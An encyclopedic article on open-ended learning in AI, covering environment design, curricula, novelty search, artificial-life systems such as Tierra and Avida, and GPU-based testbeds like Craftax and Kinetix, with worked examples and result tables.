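# Open-Ended Learning and Unsupervised Environment Design

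## Tasks, agents and the idea of learning without an end point

Open-ended learning is a line of artificial intelligence research that aims to build systems that keep creating new tasks for themselves and learning from them. In most machine learning, a person picks a task, such as labelling photographs or playing Go, and training ends once the program performs it well. Researchers in open-ended learning want the process to continue for as long as computing resources allow.

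The idea of open-ended learning comes partly from artificial life, the study of evolution in computer simulations, and partly from developmental robotics, which tries to build robots that acquire skills over time as children do. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) trace both origins in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, and point to more than 200 machine-learning papers that used the term in 2022. They found very few attempts to define it and no agreement on how it differs from related ideas such as lifelong or continual learning.

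### A walker and its rewards

Most systems built towards this aim use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts in is called its environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward. The agent's policy is its rule for turning observations into actions.

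A common example in this field is a simulated two-legged walker, which *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) adapted from a standard test problem. The walker is a two-dimensional hull on two legs that has to cross a course of stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. Its observation consists of 24 numbers. Ten come from rangefinders that sense the terrain, and the other 14 describe the tilt and speed of the hull, the positions and speeds of the joints, and whether the legs touch the ground. Its action consists of four numbers, one for the motor in each hip and knee. The policy that turns observations into actions is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 40 units, and learning means changing its roughly 2,800 weights.

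At each time step, the walker receives a reward of 130 times the distance it has moved forward, minus 5 times the change in its hull's tilt, minus 0.00035 times the torque its motors applied. If it falls, it receives −100 instead. An episode is one attempt at the course, and it ends when the walker falls, reaches the far end or hits the limit of 2,000 time steps. Wang and colleagues call a course solved when the walker reaches the end with a total reward of at least 230, a threshold they chose because walkers that score this high move reasonably efficiently.

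That total is the return. Many systems discount later rewards so that they count for less, which makes the return r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are successive rewards and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps late is worth about 37 per cent of the same reward now. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is "expected" because chance usually affects the terrain or the policy itself.

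The reward rule is only a stand-in for what the designer wants, and training can satisfy the rule without producing the intended behaviour. When Wang and colleagues trained walkers from scratch on a course with very wide gaps, the walkers moved forward a little, stopped at the edge of a gap and stayed there until the time ran out. The rule has a penalty of 100 for falling but none for standing still. The best of five runs scored 17.9. Such a walker is stuck at a local optimum, where a better policy exists but the small changes in behaviour that might lead to it mostly end in a fall, so training moves away from them.

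### From one course to many

A designer can leave open the height of the stumps in the walker's world, the width of the gaps, the height and number of the steps, and the roughness of the ground. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) calls an environment with free parameters like these underspecified. Fixing every parameter produces a level, which is one particular course. Because the same settings can still scatter the obstacles differently, Wang and colleagues also store a random seed with each course so that a program can rebuild it exactly. Procedural generation means building levels by program from such settings instead of drawing them by hand.

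Dennis and colleagues describe an ordinary environment by its possible actions, observations and states, the rules for how states change, what the agent observes and what reward it receives, and a discount factor. An underspecified environment adds a set Θ of possible parameter settings. A policy therefore has a separate expected return for each setting, or level. For example, a walking policy may do very well on flat ground but fall at the first stump.

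The simplest way to choose training levels is domain randomisation, which draws a level at random from a fixed distribution for each episode. The walker keeps meeting new courses, so memorising one does not help it. Dennis and colleagues identify two weaknesses. Random draws rarely produce structure (blocks scattered over a grid will hardly ever form the walls of a maze), and the distribution does not change with the agent's ability.

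How much the second weakness matters depends on the distribution, and some of what looks like a failure of randomisation comes from a badly chosen range. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared fourteen ways of choosing levels on five simulated four-legged robots, with eight numbers describing each terrain. One of the robots, the Unitree Go1, crossed 34.9 per cent of random test courses at a quarter of full difficulty after training with randomisation over the full range of terrain. It crossed 61.6 per cent when the randomisation covered only easy courses and nothing else changed.

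A curriculum is the order, or the changing mixture, in which an agent meets its tasks. An obvious curriculum for the walker starts on flat ground, adds low stumps and then raises them. Wang, Stanley and Clune (2019), in *POET*, compare this to schooling, where students learn the foundations before advanced material. Engineers who train legged robots already use a standard version, in which a robot that walks far enough moves to harder terrain and one that falls well short of the required distance moves to easier terrain. The designer still has to know in advance which tasks are harder and which tasks prepare the agent for others. Wang and colleagues doubt that people generally know this. In their experiments, practice on a harder course sometimes improved performance on an easier one.

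Zero-shot transfer is an agent's performance on levels it never met in training, with no further training. For example, a walker that has practised on stumps and gaps takes a zero-shot test when it is scored on its first attempt at a staircase. Results can depend a lot on whether the new levels come from the familiar distribution. On the Go1 robot, Gilewicz and colleagues found that easy-course randomisation and the move-up, move-down curriculum scored almost the same on random courses, at 61.6 and 62.3 per cent. On seven structured terrains that no method had trained on, including stairs, trenches and waves, they scored 38.6 and 45.8 per cent. On three of the five robots, the best method on random courses was not the best on the unfamiliar ones.

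### Why a solved task stops teaching

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes a one-player game on a 19 by 19 grid, where the aim is to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best strategy is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it learns nothing from further practice. Likewise, a walker that already has an efficient gait on flat ground gains nothing from more episodes there.

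Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, prove a version of this for bandits, which are simple problems where the agent repeatedly picks an action from a list and collects a reward. They show that with n actions, the information about the environment an agent needs to reach a given level of reward is at most the logarithm of n, because identifying one action among n takes no more than that. For 1,024 actions the limit is ten bits, however long the agent plays. Even with an infinite list, if the payoffs of the actions are independent of one another, the useful information grows at most with the logarithm of the playing time. The theorem sets no limit on what a walker could learn from a single course, since a walker is not a bandit. But it does show that a large supply of possibilities doesn't guarantee a continuing supply of useful lessons.

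Researchers usually respond by building another task by hand. Leibo and colleagues call the effort this takes the "problem problem", since the work resembles video-game design and grows with every skill the researchers want to teach. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a "learning wall" that systems hit when they run out of challenges. Natural evolution has not stopped in this way. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) observes that an ordinary algorithm ends once it has solved its problem or failed to, whereas evolution has been producing new forms of life for billions of years, and its solutions keep creating new problems. Trees, for example, were one solution to the problem of survival, and their existence made giraffes possible.

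### The aim, the phenomenon and the methods

Open-ended learning can be pursued without a walker, a level or even reinforcement learning. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) studies it by putting AI models in the place of visitors to Picbreeder, a website where people bred new images from existing ones. The paper calls creating credibly open-ended artificial systems an open problem. Formal definitions of open-endedness exist, most of them based on whether a system's output stays new to an observer, but they remain disputed.

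Leibo and colleagues define an autocurriculum as a sequence of challenges that arises by itself when several learners adapt to one another. It can happen whether or not anyone intended it. For example, adding an opponent who plays white turns a solitaire game on a Go board into Go, which has occupied people for millennia. When two walkers on the same course are each rewarded for pushing the other over, every improvement in one makes the other's task harder. Progress isn't guaranteed, because the pair may repeat the same cycle of strategies, as players of rock-paper-scissors do. Some writers use the term more loosely, and Samvelyan applies it to automatic curricula in general.

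Unsupervised environment design is a family of methods for choosing levels. Dennis and colleagues define the problem as taking an underspecified environment and the agent's current policy, and producing a distribution over levels that best supports further learning. A function Λ assigns to each policy π a probability distribution over the settings in Θ. Domain randomisation is the special case where Λ returns the same uniform distribution for every π. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes the problem as a game between a student, which maximises its return, and a teacher, which picks the levels that score highest on its own measure. In this game, domain randomisation is a teacher that scores all levels equally. A popular alternative measure is regret, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the student's return there.

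*Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) points out a difficulty with adaptive teachers. With such a teacher, the distribution of levels depends on the student's learning history, so the problem the student is trying to solve keeps changing while it learns.

Developers can use environment design methods without aiming for learning that has no end point. Dennis and colleagues motivate their work with a robot that picks objects out of a warehouse bin, where no developer could list every way the objects might lie. A company could use environment design to train that robot and stop once it drops few enough objects.

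### The shared loop

Systems in this area differ in almost every part, but they share a five-step loop. For the walker, the loop goes like this.

1. Generate candidate tasks. A program proposes new courses, by drawing terrain settings at random or by altering a course that the walker can already cross. Other systems use a trained network or a language model here, and in competitive games the opponent does the job.
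2. Filter them. The system throws out courses that have little to teach this walker at this moment. Wang and colleagues drop any new course on which the walker's starting score is below 50 or above 300.
3. Train the walker on the courses that remain.
4. Keep what is useful. Courses that still have something to teach go into a store for later, and in some systems so do policies that might serve as a starting point elsewhere.
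5. Measure. Test the walker on courses held back from training, check whether the new courses still differ from the old ones, and go back to the first step.

Domain randomisation is this loop without the filtering and storage, so it takes little compute. In the comparison by Gilewicz and colleagues, methods that store scored levels used a fifth to a quarter of their simulated steps for scoring, and the robot learned nothing from those steps. Every stage of the loop can also fail. The generator may produce a gap that no walker could jump, the filter may reject the course from which the robot would have learned the most, new training may erase old skills, and a test on familiar courses may not reveal any of these problems.

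Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, expect the walker's progress in this loop to level off once it can cross every terrain that the environment's few parameters can describe. The solitaire player reaches the same kind of limit in a smaller set of tasks.

Some researchers think a learning loop that never ran out of new tasks could lead to general intelligence. Their reason, given by Stanley and colleagues, is that evolution, an open-ended process, produced human minds. Others worry about control. Even Hughes and colleagues, who are among the strongest advocates of the approach, describe open-ended systems as "increasingly unpredictable by design" and hard for a human designer to guide.

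## Searching without a fixed goal: novelty search and artificial life

Artificial life researchers tried to create an open-ended process by imitating natural evolution, which has no target beyond survival and reproduction. They built simulated worlds in which programs copy themselves imperfectly and compete for space, then left the worlds running.

### Tierra and Avida

*Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* (Thomas Ray, 1992) describes Tierra, one of the first artificial life worlds. Its creatures are short programs in a block of computer memory that holds about 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote the first creature by hand, an 80-instruction program that could only find its own beginning and end, reserve free memory and copy itself there. The system gives each program processor time in turn, without scoring it, and occasionally flips a random bit. When the memory is about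 80 per cent full, the system deletes programs, starting with old and error-prone ones.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. In one case, a single flipped bit made a creature miscalculate its length as 45 instructions, so its offspring lacked the copying routine. The offspring still reproduced by running a neighbour's routine, since Tierra lets programs execute one another's code but not overwrite it. Creatures of 79 instructions that resisted the parasites became common, and then 51-instruction parasites overcame this resistance. Other creatures captured the processor time of any parasite that tried to use their code, which drove the parasites extinct. At the end of a run of fifteen billion instructions, Ray found a creature that copied three instructions on each pass of its copying loop instead of one, a technique that human programmers also use.

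Tierra did not keep producing new things. In long runs where the settings favoured neither large nor small programs, programs of roughly the ancestor's size dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions. Then, within a million or two instructions, programs 400 to 800 instructions long replaced them, and Ray never saw a population leave that range. He had argued that evolving machine code should be able to reach any level of complexity, because similar instruction sets can express any computation. But the ability to express complex programs does not create selection pressure for them. Lehman and Stanley (2011) reviewed Tierra and related systems in *Abandoning Objectives* and concluded that all of them struggle to keep producing new things. Many researchers responded by calling for more detailed and lifelike worlds.

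Avida builds on Tierra's ideas and adds rewards for particular abilities. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used it to run populations of up to 3,600 programs, which earned extra processor time by computing any of nine logic functions. The simplest function doubled a program's speed. The hardest, EQU, which marks every position where two strings of bits agree, multiplied it by 32. The starting program could copy itself but could not compute any of the nine functions.

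EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50, the researchers rewarded only EQU, and it never evolved, even though these populations tried more programs on average (21.5 million, against 12.2 million). The simpler functions served as stepping stones, intermediate solutions that make a later one reachable. When the researchers left one or two of these functions unrewarded, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU, so no particular one was essential.

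Some of the mutations that led to EQU were harmful when they occurred. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the last mutation before EQU appeared destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first program to compute EQU, the program lost that ability. Three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU depended on a harmful mutation of this kind.

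The experiment is strong evidence against rewarding only the final goal. It is weaker evidence against goals in general, because the researchers designed the ladder of nine functions themselves. Once a population computes all nine, it can gain more only by copying itself more efficiently.

### Deceptive objectives

Someone with an ambitious goal usually can't lay out such a ladder, because nobody knows what the rungs are. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive when a reasonable search that follows the objective is unlikely to reach it in a reasonable time. Their everyday example is the woven finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart, the direct way out, and loosens when you push them together. The walker that stops at the edge of a gap also faces a deceptive problem.

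*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues more generally that measures of progress give less useful information as objectives become more ambitious. The Avida result fits this claim, but a handful of experiments cannot establish it for ambitious objectives in general.

Lehman and Stanley proposed dropping the objective during the search and rewarding each candidate for behaving differently from what the search has already found. They called the method novelty search. In their maze experiment, where small neural networks steer a simulated robot, it works like this:

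1. Choose a description of behaviour and a way to measure distance between two behaviours. For the maze, the description is the robot's final position, and the distance is the squared straight-line distance between two final positions.
2. Create a population of 250 simple networks, run each one in the maze and record where its robot ends up.
3. Give each network a novelty score, which is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past discoveries. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15.
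4. Add a network's behaviour to the archive if its novelty score is above a threshold.
5. Breed from the networks with the highest novelty scores, with random changes that sometimes add new neurons or connections. Return to running and scoring, and stop when some robot happens to reach the goal.

In symbols, the novelty of a behaviour x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

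where μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours. With k = 3 and neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, the score is 2. A robot whose nearest neighbours lie at 20, 30 and 40 scores 30 and is much more likely to have offspring.

Novelty search differs from random wandering because its archive discourages it from revisiting old behaviours and its networks start small, so simple behaviours come first. There are only so many of these. A two-legged robot, for example, can fall over in a limited number of ways, and once the archive holds them, the easiest way to do something new is to stay upright a little longer.

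### The maze and the biped

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with an otherwise identical evolutionary program that rewarded the robot for finishing close to the goal. They ran each method 40 times on each of two mazes with dead ends near the goal, for up to 250,000 trials per run. As a control, they also ran the program with random scores.

On the easier maze, novelty search and objective-based search, which rewards closeness to the goal, both always succeeded, but novelty search took 18,274 trials on average and objective-based search took 56,334. On the harder maze, a robot has to move well away from the goal before it can reach it. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs. Objective-based search solved it in three, no better than search with random scores, which solved it in four.

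The second test was a three-dimensional walking robot with six joint movements and only two sensors, one for each foot's contact with the ground. The objective rewarded the square of the distance travelled in 15 seconds, while novelty search compared the positions of the robot's centre of mass at one-second intervals. Over 50 runs, robots from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average and 13.7 metres at best, compared with 2.88 and 6.8 metres for robots from the objective. The gap between the averages was smaller than in the maze, and the standard deviation for novelty search was 2.57 metres, so many of its runs did no better than the objective. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is the better method. Because it does not favour refinement, they suggest using it to find a rough solution and then using an objective to improve that solution.

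### Picbreeder and the skull

Picbreeder, the website where people breed images, gives another example of stepping stones. Each image comes from a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a shade of grey. A visitor sees 15 candidates, picks the ones they like, and gets a new generation of altered copies. They can publish the result for other people to continue. One line of images led to a recognisable skull in 74 generations. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the people who chose them were not trying to breed a skull.

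In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) took six Picbreeder images and tried to breed them again as explicit targets. They used the site's own software but replaced the human visitor with a program, which scored each candidate by how closely its pixels, and the changes between neighbouring pixels, matched the target. They raised the population from 15 to 150 and did 20 runs for each image, with up to 30,000 generations per run.

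| Target image | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Connections in the original network | Average connections in successful copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | 12 | none |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | 75 | none |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | 57 | none |

A failed skull run tested about 4.5 million images, compared with roughly 1,100 for the original skull. The successful copies were also clumsier, because the program improved the likeness piece by piece, adding a bit of network each time. Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of likeness would not have helped, since the early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye and a stricter measure would have rejected them sooner.

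The comparison is uneven because the skull is one of the few images people happened to find among a vast number they did not. Woolley and Stanley say that even a person who sets out to breed the skull from scratch has virtually no chance of succeeding. So their experiment shows that likeness to the target is a poor guide, but not that an undirected search can find a chosen target. They argue that a search should instead get credit for steadily producing interesting results. On Picbreeder, however, people judged what was interesting, and an automatic system needs another source for that judgement. Some researchers now use language models.

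### Most new behaviour is worthless

Lehman and Stanley themselves found the main weakness of novelty search, which is that it does poorly when many new behaviors are useless for the task. They removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that a robot could wander off into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and objective-based search in 2. Every stopping point outside the maze counted as new, but reaching one did not help the search find a way through the maze. Most problems of practical interest have far more room for useless new behavior than this maze.

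Novelty search therefore requires someone to decide which differences in behaviour count. In the closed maze, Lehman and Stanley described each robot by where it stopped, because the task was to reach a particular place. Their knowledge of the goal thus shaped the behaviour measure, even though the search did not use the goal itself. When they described each robot by its distance from the goal instead, success fell from 39 of 40 runs to 11. That measure treats robots in opposite corners as the same if they are equally far from the goal, which hides useful stepping stones.

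The measure doesn't have to be precise. Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times along its path, which gave 400 numbers per behaviour, and performance did not drop significantly. They also laid a four-by-four grid over the maze and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. With this grid, the search took about three times as long but still solved the maze consistently. These results suggest that a rough measure is enough if it reflects the layout of the problem, at least in a closed maze where the walls already rule out most pointless behaviour. Lehman and Stanley also mention a universal distance, based on the length of the shortest description of a behaviour, as a way to avoid choosing a measure by hand, but it would count pointless differences too.

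### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality diversity methods look for variety and also reward performance, but a candidate competes only with others that behave like it. A widely used example is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The designer picks a few features of behaviour and divides each into bins to make a grid. For the two-legged walker, the features might be the height of the hull and the share of time that both feet are off the ground. The program puts some random policies into the grid, then repeatedly picks a stored policy, alters a copy slightly, runs it and finds the cell that matches its behaviour. If that cell is empty or its occupant has a lower score, the new policy goes in.

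Each cell in the grid works as a separate goal, so a slow crouching gait never has to compete with a fast hopping one. A small change to a crouching gait may still produce a better hop than any already in the grid. The new policy then replaces the one in the hopping cell, where progress may have stopped long before. This is called goal switching, and POET moves walkers between courses on the same principle.

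The designer still has to choose the features, and the grid fixes in advance what counts as different. The grid also grows quickly with the number of features. With ten bins per feature, two features make 100 cells and six make a million. Once good policies occupy the reachable cells, the search can only refine them.

### A pass mark instead of a ranking

Another reply to the problem of worthless novelty is a minimal criterion, a pass mark that a candidate must meet to reproduce. Candidates that pass are not ranked against one another. On Earth the pass mark is to survive long enough to reproduce, and bacteria and whales both meet it. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, build on this idea and propose four conditions that any open-ended evolutionary system must satisfy:

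1. Individuals must meet a minimal criterion before they reproduce, and it must be hard enough to rule out trivial behaviour. The first individual must already meet it, or evolution cannot start.
2. New individuals must create new ways of meeting the criterion, as trees did for giraffes.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world, because no designer could foresee every opportunity.
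4. The size and complexity of individuals must have no built-in limit.

The list doesn't include competition or ranking by fitness. Soros and Stanley don't claim that the four conditions are sufficient. If they are right that the conditions are necessary, a world should stall when the ways to meet the criterion for reproducing are fixed from the start. Avida, with its fixed list of rewards, looks like an example.

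Soros and Stanley tested the need for new opportunities in a world called Chromaria. Its creatures are coloured shapes, and each gets one chance to plant itself, which works only if the colours it senses around it closely match its own. At first, creatures can plant only at the world's coloured borders. But planted creatures stay where they are, so a new colour in one creature gives others a new place to plant. In the control version, creatures could not sense one another. They ran each version ten times, five times from each of two starting creatures, for 50,000 reproductions. Creatures in the normal version spread and developed new colour groups in every run, and those in the control version never did. The creatures' paths varied about 3.4 times as much in the normal version as in the control from one starting creature, and 2.5 times as much from the other.

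This supports one of the four conditions in one small world, and 50,000 reproductions cannot show that the variety would continue indefinitely. Soros and Stanley also needed a first creature that could already plant itself, which they found with novelty search. Experimenters must also choose how strict to make the minimal criterion. If it is too easy to meet, the results are dull, and if it is too hard, few lineages can change. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) describes the criterion as a lever on the speed and open-endedness of evolution, and notes that little is known about how to use such levers.

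Brant and Stanley (2017) removed the behaviour measure and the archive in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, which evolves a population of mazes alongside a population of navigators. A navigator can reproduce only if it solves at least one maze, and a maze can reproduce only if at least one navigator solves it. A single run produced a wide range of increasingly complex mazes, along with navigators that could solve them. POET uses a similar criterion to filter new courses.

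Brant and Stanley chose mazes as the problem and solving them as the test, though they did not have to specify which differences between mazes matter. Their criterion also puts little pressure on navigators to become good at mazes in general, because each navigator needs to solve only one. Such a system could keep adding mazes, each with its own specialist, without ever producing an agent that could solve a maze it had not seen.

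## Choosing the space of possible environments

Brant and Stanley's system could keep producing new mazes, but never a staircase or an opponent. Every generator has a limit like this, which the designer sets before training by choosing how to describe a level. That choice determines the environment space, the set of all levels the generator can produce, and a teacher can only pick levels from that set.

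### Five ways to describe a level

The simplest description of an environment is a short list of numbers, such as the stump heights and gap widths in the walker's courses or the eight terrain settings that Gilewicz and colleagues used for their robots. A designer can cap each number so that few courses are impossible, but no setting of these numbers will produce a door or a ladder. A later version of POET generates the ground with a small neural network, which allows many more shapes but can still only vary the terrain.

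A grid layout gives the generator more freedom, because it can make each square a wall, floor or some object. The task usually stays the same (reach the goal), so the program can always check whether the agent has succeeded.

A small language of rules and goals lets the task itself vary. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov et al., 2023) provides such a language for grid worlds. In one of its tasks, putting a blue pyramid next to a purple square turns both into a red circle, and the agent succeeds when the red circle stands next to a green one. The generator works backwards from a goal. It picks rules that produce the objects the goal needs, then rules that produce the objects those rules need, and puts only the starting objects on the grid, so a chain of steps to the goal always exists. It also adds rules that waste a needed object. Each object appears only once, so an agent that triggers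 one of these rules can no longer reach the goal in that attempt.

Program code gives a still broader space of environments, because a program can change the map, the rules and the goal together. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* describes a language model that writes levels for a survival game as Python programs. The system checks that each program runs, but not that an agent can reach the level's goal. Reward is also harder to get right. Without a large bonus for reaching the level's goal, agents collected the game's easy rewards and ignored the goal.

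A learned simulator is a neural network trained to predict what happens next in a world. It has no written rules that someone could check to determine whether a level is solvable or the agent has succeeded. *Dreaming in Code* runs its programs on an ordinary game engine partly to avoid this problem, because the engine keeps the mechanics consistent.

| Description of a level | Range | Solvable levels | Speed | Reward |
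|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few numbers | Variations on one task | Most, if the designer caps the values | Fast | Exact |
| Grid layout | Many shapes, usually one task | Few long mazes under random drawing, all with a maze-building algorithm | Very fast | Exact |
| Rules and goals | Millions of tasks with the same few kinds of object | All, until the agent wastes an object | Very fast, but slower with more rules | Exact |
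| Program code | Anything the engine can run | Unknown until an agent tries | Depends on the engine, plus the time to write the code | Only as good as the code |
| Learned simulator | Whatever the training data covers | Unknown | Slow, since a network computes every step | Needs a separate judge |

### Counting mazes

A five-by-five grid with the start in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right has 23 other squares. Each is either wall or floor, so there are 2²³, or 8,388,608, possible layouts. If the generator picks wall or floor with equal probability for each square, both squares next to the start will be walls in a quarter of layouts, and the same is true of the goal. Only 9/16 of layouts leave both corners open, so at least 7/16, or about 44 per cent, cannot be solved.

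The most direct route takes 8 moves, and the hardest layouts require 16. In one of these, the route runs along the top row, down the right edge, back along the middle row, down the left edge and along the bottom row. This layout needs walls in eight specific squares and floor in the other 15, and opening any wall creates a shortcut. The only other layout that requires 16 moves is its mirror image across the diagonal. The coin-tossing generator will draw one of the two about once in 4.2 million levels.

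Changing the share of walls doesn't help much. With few walls the route is nearly direct, and with many the start and goal are usually cut off from each other. On a very large random grid, a route from one side to the other almost always exists if more than about 59 per cent of the squares are open, and almost never exists if fewer are.

A better generator builds only solvable mazes instead of drawing squares at random. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) used Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with every cell walled off and removes walls in random order, skipping any wall between two cells that are already connected. Every maze has exactly one route between any two cells, which makes the mazes less varied because they never contain loops or open rooms.

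### How many levels an agent needs

An agent can memorise a small set of levels without learning the skill they all require. Cobbe and colleagues measured this with CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs past obstacles to a coin at the far end. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels for 256 million steps each, and another agent on an unlimited supply, of which it encountered about two million. They tested every agent on new levels from the same generator, and repeated the experiment with random mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares. The table gives the percentage of levels their deeper network solved.

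| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | Mazes, training levels | Mazes, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | not run | not run |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | not run | not run | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| 128,000 | not run | not run | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

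The gap between performance on training levels and on new ones closes at about 16,000 training levels in CoinRun and about 128,000 in the mazes. The size of the gap also depends on the agent. A smaller network trained on 4,000 CoinRun levels solved only 78.4 per cent of new ones.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the test to Procgen, a set of 16 games in which they believed more than 99 per cent of levels were solvable. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels to do as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on. In many of the games, larger training sets also raised scores on the training levels, which the researchers attributed to the mixture of easy and hard levels acting as a curriculum. Other agents trained on one fixed sequence of levels. They became competent at the early levels,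 but when the order was made random, the results showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

In both studies the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so the results show how many levels it takes to prevent memorising, but not whether an agent could cope with a different kind of level. The five-by-five grid has over eight million layouts, far more than 10,000, but all of them are small mazes.

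### Simulators that run on the accelerator

Researchers used to run the environment on the main processor and the neural network on a graphics processor (GPU), copying data between the two at every step. JAX, a programming library released in 2018, made it easier to write environments that run on the GPU or a similar accelerator chip, with thousands of copies in parallel. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) rewrote Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft, in JAX and made it about 250 times faster. A standard learning algorithm trained for a billion steps in 51 minutes on one GPU and reached 90 per cent of the maximum reward.

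The same group compared Box2D, an established physics engine that runs on the CPU, with their own GPU engine, Jax2D. During training, Box2D ran at most 24,000 steps a second and Jax2D 824,000. Without any learning, Box2D was faster until the number of parallel copies reached 1,024, because Jax2D computes a possible collision for every pair of shapes, whether or not they touch. It does this because all the copies on a GPU have to run the same instructions.

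Fast simulation makes it practical to test levels before training on them. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) run the agent on a large batch of random levels and keep those it solves sometimes but not always. For their mazes, each batch has 25,000 levels and runs for 2,000 steps per level, which adds 50 million steps that don't train the agent. On a GPU these steps took 2.2 seconds, and the training that followed took 35 seconds. At the 24,000 steps a second that Box2D reached, they would take about 35 minutes. The whole maze run lasted 28 minutes and 32 seconds, 21 seconds longer than domain randomisation. Testing levels adds more time where simulation is slower. With four robots moving at once, their method took about 25 hours, while a rival method that edits stored levels took about 18.

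### What the current testbeds are for

MiniGrid is a collection of small grid worlds in which the agent sees only a patch of squares in front of it and usually earns a reward only at the goal. *Online Optimization of Curriculum Learning Schedules using Evolutionary Optimization* (2024) uses two of its tasks, one where the agent must find a key to open a door and one where it must avoid moving opponents. MiniGrid suits quick comparisons that need little compute, but it no longer distinguishes well between methods. Rutherford and colleagues found that most methods did about equally well on hand-designed mazes, and that clear differences appeared only on the levels where each agent performed worst.

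XLand-MiniGrid tests whether an agent can work out an unfamiliar task by trial and error, without being told the rules or the goal. It comes with sets of up to three million tasks. Nikulin and colleagues trained an agent on one of the most varied sets for a trillion steps, and it still performed well below the best possible level. Because the program has access to each task's rules, it can also compute the full sequence of steps to a solution, which *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses as training material.

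Craftax tests long exploration in one complicated world. It extends Crafter to nine floors with 65 achievements, and it shuffles potion effects every episode, so the agent has to rediscover them. A billion steps correspond to more than six years of non-stop human play.

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tests a broad space of environments in which each level is a collection of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. In every level, the agent gets a reward of 1 for making the green shape touch the blue one and loses 1 if the green shape touches a red one. The levels include walking robots, pinball and a car that has to jump a gap. The paper trains agents on random scenes and tests them on 74 hand-made ones. An agent trained on small scenes solved most of the small test levels at the first attempt, but progress on large scenes was slow.

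Most work on environment design used MiniGrid mazes, whose agents only turn or step from square to square, so Rutherford and colleagues built JaxNav, which is closer to real robotics. Its wheeled robots steer continuously around an 11 by 11 metre map, using simulated laser rangefinders.

Newer testbeds include *JAXenstein* (2026), which runs first-person, three-dimensional mazes on the GPU, and *Factoriax* (2026), which does the same for a factory-building game in the style of Factorio. *PlayTrain* (2026) uses games that language models write in JavaScript. *GlyphBench* (2026) uses older environments to train language models, and its 362 tasks include 71 from MiniGrid, 61 from Craftax and 16 from Procgen.

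### Spaces that are too narrow or too wide

When a space is too narrow, the agent's score rises to near the maximum and stays there, even on new levels from the generator. This happened with Crafter once researchers could run it for a billion steps, so Matthews and colleagues built the harder version.

A learning curve can flatten because the space is too narrow or because the agent can't solve the remaining tasks. On the full Craftax game, agents trained for ten billion steps did barely better than agents trained for one billion, and still made no progress on the harder achievements. A designer can tell the two cases apart by sampling a few thousand random levels and recording how often the agent solves each one. If it solves nearly all of them, the agent has little left to learn in that space. If the scores stay low, the tasks are too hard for the agent or impossible.

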